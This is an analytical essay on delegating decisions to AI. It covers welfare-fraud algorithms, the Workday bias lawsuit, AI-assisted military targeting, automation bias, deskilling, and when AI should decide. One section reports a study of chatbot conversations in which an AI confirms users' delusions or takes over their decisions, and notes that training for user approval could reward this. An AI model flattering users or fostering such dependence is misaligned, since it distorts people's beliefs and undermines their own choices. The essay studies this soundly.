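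The authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or migrants' children, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). A lawyer who represented some of them, a few members of parliament and two news organisations exposed the scandal. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered each victim at least €30,000, although assessing the claims has taken years. The figure of nearly 35,000 does not show how many parents the model selected, because fraud teams also investigated whole childminding agencies and their customers without it. The model probably made discrimination more systematic, but the harsh repayment rule caused much of the financial damage.

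### Job applicants against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. He sued Workday in February 2023. The court dismissed his claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but allowed a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In May 2025 the court let people over 40 join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In April 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, so private lawsuits like this one now matter more.

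The dispute covers three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants who might suit a new vacancy. Workday argues that employers choose whether to switch these features on, and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. On 10 November 2026 it asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the wider class actions that the plaintiffs had requested in September. Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which works from the filings.

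That may be true, and it illustrates the applicants' difficulty. A rejected applicant gets an email or hears nothing, and cannot tell whether a program ranked the application or a recruiter read it. The data Workday disclosed did not include ages, so the plaintiffs' expert could not test for age bias.

Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But this doesn't compare success rates, and most applications fail everywhere, so it is weak evidence about whether the software made failure more likely for older people. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated, and nobody has received compensation. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

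### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

In 2019 Amsterdam set out to avoid the earlier Dutch mistakes. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over from caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and excluded nationality, gender and age. A flag did not automatically stop anyone's money. One employee checked whether the case was worth investigating, another investigated it and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

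The city tested the first version on real applications, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation by a group of journalists who obtained the code and test results, gives the figures:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
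| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The second row suggests bias against foreigners, who were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation. The third suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often mistakes. If the true rate of errors differs between groups, a model generally cannot satisfy every such definition of fairness at once. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it cared most about the burden on innocent people.

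To reduce the bias, the city changed how much weight each past case carried in training. It gave less weight to cases in which people with a non-Western nationality had made errors and more to cases in which they had made none. On the test data, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

The city then used the model on live applications for about three months in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found something barely changed. This was partly because the threshold for a flag was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the model greatly overestimated how common problems were. The city could have raised the threshold, but the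 new bias was harder to explain.

Amsterdam dropped Smart Check in November 2023. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot gave positive results on the chosen measures, and the city council ended the project over concerns about bias and personal data. Lighthouse's account is more convincing because it gives the city's own figures, although the city could not reproduce all of its earlier results. The council's concerns were real too. In March 2022, a panel that included welfare recipients had called for the project to stop, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

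### The strike on a school in Minab

Armed forces use AI to help choose targets. Maven, a system that the software company Palantir supplies to the American military, combines satellite images with other intelligence and suggests targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, it helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is over 40 an hour, but planners prepare many targets in advance, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent checking each one.

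One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

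The deaths and Maven's use in the campaign are established, but it is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the school as a target or what its operators checked. Outdated intelligence can also lead to deadly strikes without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after analysts misidentified the building and outdated databases failed to reveal the mistake. If AI contributed at Minab, it may have done so by letting planners approve more targets than they could check against recent images.

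### Do human bureaucracies fail in the same way?

In all three benefit scandals, software let the agency accuse far more people than its staff could have managed. The agency then treated each accusation as correct unless the person disproved it, without clearly explaining the basis for it. Appeals failed, came too late or corrected only the case being appealed.

Most of these failures can happen without a computer. In the 2010s Britain's Home Office demanded that people who had arrived legally from the Caribbean decades earlier prove their right to stay, sometimes with several documents for every year of residence. Many members of this "Windrush generation" lost jobs or medical care, and the government wrongly deported some. In the Netherlands in 1984, a welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a single mother, because a neighbour who worked there had secretly recorded visits from a male friend.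 She had to go to court to overturn the decision. Officials chose to put the burden of proof on the weaker party in these cases, as they did in the automated ones.

Software makes the most difference to scale. An office that wants to accuse 20,000 people a week by hand must first hire and train staff, who may object to weak cases. A faulty formula also produces the same error in every case, while caseworkers' errors vary. One advantage of this uniformity is that a single decision can undo the damage. Australia could at once cancel all the debts based on averaging, but the Home Office had to examine the Windrush cases person by person.

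Human decisions are not always easier to inspect than a model's. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it needed something to compare its Smart Check model with. It found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing. Amsterdam later abandoned Smart Check and went back to relying on its caseworkers.

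## Why do people who are formally in charge stop deciding?

Many of the systems described so far left a person formally in charge. A Dutch official reviewed the benefit applications that scored as risky, and American judges are allowed to ignore a defendant's score. But people with the final say may rarely use it. Economists studying bosses and their staff explained why in the 1990s.

### Formal and real authority

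Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows much less than the subordinate usually does better to approve the proposal, because an uninformed choice could turn out worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

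The same reasoning applies if an AI system takes the subordinate's place. Suppose that a human investigates each decision and finds the best option, worth 1, with probability E. Being thorough takes effort, which costs the human E²/2, so each extra bit of certainty costs more than the last. The AI finds its own preferred option with probability e. That option is worth only a fraction a to the human, because the AI's goals may differ slightly from the human's. The human chooses the best option if they have found it and otherwise approves whatever the AI proposes. If neither finds anything, nothing happens. The human can expect to gain

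E + (1 − E) × e × a − E²/2

Investigating pays only to the extent that it improves on the AI's proposal, which is worth e × a on average. The human therefore does best by choosing

E = 1 − e × a

Here are the results for a mediocre AI and a very good one:

| | Mediocre AI | Very good AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI finds an option (e) | 60% | 98% |
| Value of that option to the human (a) | 0.8 | 0.95 |
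| Decisions the human settles | 52% | 7% |
| Decisions the AI settles | 29% | 91% |
| Decisions nobody settles | 19% | 2% |

The law is the same in both columns, and the human could overrule the AI at any time. The human is also better off with the very good AI, since their expected gain after accounting for effort rises from 0.62 to 0.93. A manager who approves nearly everything an excellent assistant proposes may be using their time well.

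That conclusion depends on the human knowing how good the AI is. Suppose a software update cuts the value of the very good AI's options from 0.95 to 0.5. A human who noticed would investigate much more, settle 51% of decisions and gain 0.62, while one who did not notice would go on settling 7% and gain 0.52. People who rarely investigate have few chances to notice such a drop.

The model also includes only the decision's value to the person in charge. If a wrongful refusal does a caseworker no harm, the caseworker may be content with a system that claimants would consider terrible.

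### Why a better AI can weaken human effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to an organisation that must choose whether an employee or an AI gets the final say. The employee works less as the AI improves. The effect is stronger when the AI has the final say, because the employee's work then matters only when the AI fails. Athey and colleagues compare this to falling asleep at the wheel.

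In the simplest example, the lost effort can outweigh what the AI contributes. If the employee's preferred choice is worth 90% as much to the organisation as the ideal one, an AI with the final say would have to find the ideal choice about 89% of the time before the organisation did better with it than without it. The 89% is only an illustration, because the example favours people by assuming that an employee without AI always finds an answer.

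An organisation might therefore prefer a less reliable AI, or even an "antagonistic" one, whose choices the employee dislikes enough to work hard to avoid them. But few managers would buy worse software on purpose. A more practical way to keep people putting in effort is to make them record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among several remedies.

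Both models assume that people know how good the AI is and choose their effort accordingly. They leave out habit, fear of blame and the gradual loss of skill, all of which could make people defer more than the models predict.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%. These figures all come from scans with a suggestion, so some of the gap must come from right suggestions helping the radiologists rather than wrong ones misleading them.

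*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. The review adds that showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. It also says that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict both results, since checking takes more effort in these cases.

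Some groups wrongly defer to AI more often than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed an AI's incorrect advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the West Point military academy. Training may explain the difference, but the groups probably also differ in age and education. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that the AI fails to mention.

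Judges seem to resist automation bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. The first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect. This may be because judges have three advantages that a recruiter with 500 applications lacks. They have to hear the case anyway, so the score saves them little work. They also hear from two sides with opposing interests, and their jobs don't depend on agreeing with software.

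### Too many decisions, too little time

Aghion and Tirole extend their model to a boss with several subordinates who compete for the boss's attention. If one person supervises ten copies of the mediocre AI, the share of decisions that person settles falls from 52% to about 5%. The AI settles 57%, and 38% go unsettled. Overload can therefore give an AI real authority that its performance doesn't justify. Urgency has a similar effect, because a proper investigation takes up time in which the decision would be useful.

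*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes an extreme case. The American health insurer Cigna used a program to flag claims in which the test did not match the diagnosis, and its doctors signed the refusals in batches. They refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

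Laboratory evidence on time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that earlier research disagrees about whether time pressure worsens the bias, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. But hurrying people in a laboratory is different from giving them more files than they can read, since even a doctor with no automation bias could not have checked a file in 1.2 seconds.

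### Blame

Caseworkers can put part of the blame for a mistake on the software if they followed it, but not if they overrode it. Suppose they are blamed three times as much for a mistaken override as for a mistaken agreement. A caseworker trying to minimise blame would then override the software only when at least 75% sure it was wrong, and would sign a decision they thought was 60% likely to be wrong.

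Managers can create this imbalance deliberately. Ross and Herman reported in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023) that a UnitedHealth subsidiary wanted patients' stays to be within 1% of the length projected by its nH Predict program. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline. Such a target makes it risky for employees to override the program, even when everyone agrees that the program can be wrong.

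There is little direct research on how people assign blame for overriding AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a hypothetical case in which a treatment harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, the jurors judged the doctor more leniently for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor more leniently for rejecting its advice than for accepting it. The first result doesn't isolate the effect of overriding the AI, because a doctor who rejected its advice also departed from standard care.

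### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people get worse at work they share with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. The centres then used AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

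The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations almost doubled. The fall was largest at centres that had started with high detection rates, and those rates might have fallen back towards normal anyway. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

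The fall is harder to interpret because in the later period the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. If AI had merely weakened unaided detection, doctors using AI should have found adenomas at least as often as before. Something else, such as the heavier workload or a different mix of patients, may have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefits because they compared it with doctors whom AI had already made less attentive.

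Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without AI, which sounds more like inattention than a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial supports that reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Polish doctors knew that the AI would be back within days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had to manage without it. Any loss of attention may therefore end once the AI is withdrawn. The trial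 could have missed a modest change, especially among the less experienced doctors, some of whom did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

Skills can fade over longer periods. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. People may also never learn the skill at all. The same article reports an Anthropic experiment in which 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did especially badly on questions about finding errors.

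Finding errors is the skill a reviewer needs. If employers also hire fewer juniors in occupations exposed to AI, as American payroll data suggest, fewer people will learn the work well enough to check it. In twenty years, organisations could then still have the right to overrule their systems but have nobody who can tell when to do so.

### Deferring by choice

People also hand over decisions when no employer is pressing them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It counts people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Relying on AI does not meet this definition by itself, just as someone who forgets how to navigate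 because they have GPS has lost a skill but is not disempowered.

It is rarely possible to tell a person's true values from a conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude rate that potential in each conversation, from none to severe. In a severe case, the AI might confirm a user's delusion, or the user might leave most of their decisions to it. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them and came back for the next message.

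Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software. Clear signs of actual harm were even rarer. In 0.018% of conversations, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message they regretted. That is probably an underestimate, because people may never tell the chatbot about their regrets.

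In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated above average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs. This seems to be because users had come to regret those actions but still held the false beliefs. Training an AI mainly to please users could therefore encourage some disempowering answers. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such answers.

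The study covers one company's product and relies on Claude's ratings, though these were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. It also provides little evidence about officials. Unlike someone who lets a chatbot write his messages, a claimant whose caseworker defers to AI cannot opt out.

### Competition between organisations

An organisation that wants its staff to keep deciding may lose to competitors that rely more on AI. Sharma and colleagues argue that before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If such teams are faster or more capable, they can win even when their work no longer reflects what their human members value. Sharma and colleagues do not test this prediction.

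Suppose two competing lenders use software that scores loan applications for almost nothing, but one also pays £14 to have a person check each decision. In every 100 applications, the checker corrects two wrongful refusals, each of which would have cost the applicant £1,000. The checks cost £1,400 and prevent £2,000 of harm, so they are worthwhile overall. But the lender earns only £100 from each customer it wins back, so it spends £1,400 to gain £200. Its rival saves a net £12 per application by not checking, and can offer cheaper loans. Most borrowers will choose the cheaper loan, since few expect to be wrongly refused.

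As in the layoff trap, most of the harm falls on someone else. Armies face a more dangerous version, because an enemy that approves strikes faster may hit first. But people can also stop deciding without competition, as they did at the agencies behind Robodebt and MiDAS, which had no rivals.

Customers will pay for review when they would suffer from the mistakes themselves and can tell a careful supplier from a careless one. A company that buys legal advice, for example, may insist that a lawyer read the contract. But automated decisions often hurt people who aren't the customers. Workday's software is paid for by employers rather than by the applicants they reject. Benefit claimants also can't switch to another welfare office.

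Courts can change the lender's calculation by making it pay for the harm from wrongful refusals. If the lender had to compensate applicants in full, checking every application would pay for itself once at least 60% of wrongly refused applicants won their claims. Checking only the refusals would lower that threshold considerably. If 30 of the 100 applications are refused, the cost of checking falls to £420, and the checks pay for themselves once 11% of wrongly refused applicants win. Even 11% may be hard to reach. Michigan's settlement over false fraud accusations covered fewer than one in ten of the people the state had accused.

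Liability would also give insurers a reason to care whether reviewers catch errors. An insurer that has to pay for wrongful refusals could charge less to lenders whose reviewers catch errors that the insurer has planted in their files. If victims rarely won, the insurer would have little to pay out and so no reason to offer the lower price.

Some courts already refuse to let companies blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

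Courts could also weaken the incentive to review decisions. Aghion and Tirole note a growing view among legal specialists that liability should depend on real authority. Under this view, a parent company with few subsidiaries to supervise would bear more responsibility for each than one with many. If courts applied this to AI, a company with one reviewer for 10,000 decisions might owe less than a company with ten reviewers for the same number, even though it chose to hire only one.

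## When is it better to let AI decide?

An organisation whose reviewers approve nearly everything the AI recommends could give them more time and training, or it could let the AI decide alone. Robodebt is a reason to be wary of the second option, but people make bad decisions too. An organisation that refuses a better system harms the people whom its staff treat wrongly and the system would have treated correctly. These people rarely learn what they missed, so they seldom complain.

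### How well people decide

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so differences between the applicants can hardly explain the gap. At least one of the two judges must often have been wrong, but no later event shows which.

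Bail decisions are easier to check, because a released defendant either returns to court or doesn't. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used about 750,000 New York City cases to build and test a model that predicts who will miss court. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, although it predicted that most of them would not come back. In a simulation, following the model's ranking cut missed court appearances by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 42% without more missed appearances.

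Judges who are given a risk score can still decide badly by overriding it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking details of a case. Research on courts has found little sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and most of the judges in this study would have done better to rely on them more.

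### Diagnosis and breast screening

Predicting who will miss court is a narrow task. In October 2026 Microsoft published *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, which tests something closer to a doctor's whole job. The doctor or AI system gets a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to an answer. A "gatekeeper" program supplies each result from the full case record, or generates a realistic one if the record has none. Another program grades the final diagnosis.

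On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's AI diagnostic system was right 83% of the time and physicians 36%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The system uses a simulated panel of experts to decide what to ask next, and its investigations cost less than the doctors' (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*).

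The result for hard cases overstates the AI's advantage, because the physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would normally call in specialists. The physicians' score also depended on what they could look up, and was only 22% without textbooks or the internet. The emergency cases are a fairer guide to ordinary care, though they too were simulations. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), nearly half of clinical AI studies use simulated scenarios, and strong scores have not consistently led to better care.

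Harvard researchers have tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients. In one case described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the model correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, reports that at the point where staff decide how urgent a case is, the model got the diagnosis right or nearly right for 67.1% of 76 patients, compared with 55.3% for a physician. The difference is nine patients, so chance could account for some of it.

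Other tests show where models are weak. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* reports that every model in one study failed more than 80% of the time at listing the possible diagnoses, but less than 40% of the time at naming the final one. The models did worst at the start of a case, when they had little information. Microsoft's system can request more, which may be why it did better. The *Nature Medicine* comment also cites a test of 31 models on real requests for specialist advice, in which the worst model made recommendations that could have caused severe harm in 22.2% of cases. A high average score therefore doesn't show that a system is safe.

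The strongest medical evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

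Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear. In 2023, partway through the trial, Lång and colleagues reported that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

The trial counted a cancer as missed if doctors found it within about two years of a clear scan. The rate of missed cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI found nearly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later, based on the trial's rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two years, so finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. The trial is good evidence that AI can safely replace much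 of the second reading, but it doesn't yet show that fewer women will die.

### Why adding a person does not always help

A natural compromise is to let AI advise and a person decide. In a yes-or-no decision, this improves on the AI alone only if the person is right more than half the time when the two disagree. If an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a reviewer overrides it in 12, correcting 4 errors and introducing 8, the pair gets only 86 right. The reviewer may still feel useful, because 4 of the overrides did correct errors.

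*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, though better than people without AI. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text.

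Medical studies included in the *Nature Medicine* comment show a similar pattern. The scores below are not comparable between rows.

| Task | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing six written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Managing treatment in five written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Including the right diagnosis in a list of ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The 2025 study in the second row partly revises the discouraging average, since doctors with AI did about as well as the AI alone. In the first row's study, doctors barely used what the AI offered. All three studies used models that are old by late 2026. With newer models, doctors have less to add unless they know something the AI does not.

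Radiologists often have information that an AI lacks, such as a patient's clinical history. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists chest X-rays with or without the clinical history and with or without an AI's predictions. The history improved the radiologists' accuracy, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated them as independent evidence when both were based on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

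The Swedish trial divided the work similarly, using AI to direct radiologists' attention to the riskiest scans. It had no AI-only group, so it cannot show how much the remaining radiologist contributed. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest another way to divide the work. If a court can identify the judges whose overrides improve on the score, it could leave the final say with them. Courts would probably find this hard because judges guard their independence and a single judge may need years to produce enough overrides to assess.

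### Missing outcomes and wrong goals

These comparisons assume that researchers can tell which decisions were right. The Swedish researchers could, because they followed women whether or not their scans had been flagged. A court never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have returned for trial, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. A model might look better than a judge only because its data leave out what worried the judge about the people he or she jailed.

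Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this by comparing lenient and strict judges who received similar cases. In a simplified version, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can let the model pick ten of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done. The model still did better than the strict judges. But the headline estimates of 25% and 42% assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records.

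Human decision-makers have the same gap in their knowledge and usually do less to fill it. An employer that ranks applicants with software could interview a few low-ranked ones at random and see how those it hires perform. Courts can't release dangerous defendants as an experiment, so the evidence for their decisions will stay weaker.

Even a perfectly accurate prediction can serve the wrong goal. American hospitals used a program to choose patients for extra care. Its designers had chosen future medical costs as a stand-in for illness, and the program predicted those costs quite well. But hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program ranked Black patients as less needy. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, estimated that removing this bias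 would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The best reply comes from the same study. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%. Nobody could correct thousands of doctors so quickly. Someone also has to write down the software's goal, which lets others dispute it, but only if the supplier reveals it. Choosing the goal is still a political matter, as Amsterdam found when it had to decide which kind of unfairness to reduce. A model that lets courts jail fewer people for the same number of missed court dates is an improvement for anyone who cares about both, but people still have to decide how many missed court dates must be prevented to justify a night in jail.

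### The same error everywhere

If ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about one good applicant in ten million is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same program with that error rate, one in five is rejected by all ten. Real employers share prejudices, so the first figure is much too low, but the difference still matters to someone looking for work.

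Employers can also lose when they all rank candidates with the same program. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that hires can be worse overall even when the program is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. When employers judge separately, one may spot a good candidate whom another has overlooked. Each employer still has a reason to adopt the more accurate program, as in the layoff trap.

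Defenders of delegation can answer that human institutions also repeat errors on a large scale. Dutch courts upheld a ruinous reading of the benefit rules for years. An error in shared software is also easier to find, because it leaves a pattern in thousands of cases. This argument holds for a health service that tracks its results, but it is weaker in hiring, where rejected applicants are scattered among employers and nobody compares their outcomes. Using several suppliers would help, as long as they don't all build on the same model.

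### Hearings and reasons

Some objections to letting AI decide would hold even if the AI were always right. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people need to know how institutions make decisions about them so that they can plan their lives and hold those institutions to account. Someone who is told only that a program has refused their claim can do neither. Giving claimants a hearing also treats them as people with something to say.

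Human institutions often fail to explain how they reached a decision. Most rejected job applicants get no reasons, and an official may come up with reasons after making the decision. An AI system can write every claimant a full explanation in seconds, but the explanation may not describe what produced the result. A program that applies written rules is better in this respect because a claimant's adviser can check each step.

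A government can also let AI make the first decision at once and have a person hear anyone who objects. For many claimants this would be better than waiting months for an official to decide. It would not help those who never learn that they can object, like many of the people accused through MiDAS in Michigan. A hearing also matters more for some decisions than others. Someone who loses their benefits may reasonably want to argue with whoever took them away, while someone waiting for a scan result mainly wants it to be correct.

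### Conditions for delegation

Delegating decisions to AI is easiest to justify when people agree on a measurable goal, soon learn whether decisions were right, and can reverse mistakes, and when anyone affected can get a prompt review from a person who can change the result. The AI must also do the job better than the people who do it now, given the time and tools they actually have. An organisation can test this by running the system alongside its staff before giving it control. Where mistakes are permanent, the evidence of accuracy must be much stronger.

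Reading a breast scan meets most of these conditions. A biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer, and records reveal most missed ones within a few years. Follow-up tests usually correct a false alarm. A missed cancer is more serious, and the harm is sometimes irreversible. But radiologists miss cancers too, and the Swedish trial found no increase in missed cancers when AI decided which scans needed a second reader. Health services have good reason to adopt that arrangement now. The next step would be a trial in which no person reads the lowest-risk scans. Enough radiologists would have to keep practising to notice if the AI got worse.

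Refusals are harder to automate safely, even when eligibility is simple arithmetic. If wrongly refused claimants don't appeal, the errors don't show up in the results, and repaying the money later does not undo an eviction. Approvals are safer to automate because they usually leave the claimant better off. But mistaken approvals can lead to demands for repayment, and Robodebt began as an attempt to recover overpayments, so the agency should bear the cost of its own mistaken approvals. An agency that also wanted to automate refusals could send a random 50 of every 1,000 refusals to caseworkers who had not seen the AI's answer. If they found 5 wrong, about 100 of the 1,000 would probably be wrong, including many that nobody had challenged. The agency would also need to keep paying claimants until it had heard their appeals. Where eligibility depends on judgement, as with many disabilities,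 caseworkers may disagree with each other as much as with the AI, and there is a strong case for a hearing before any refusal.

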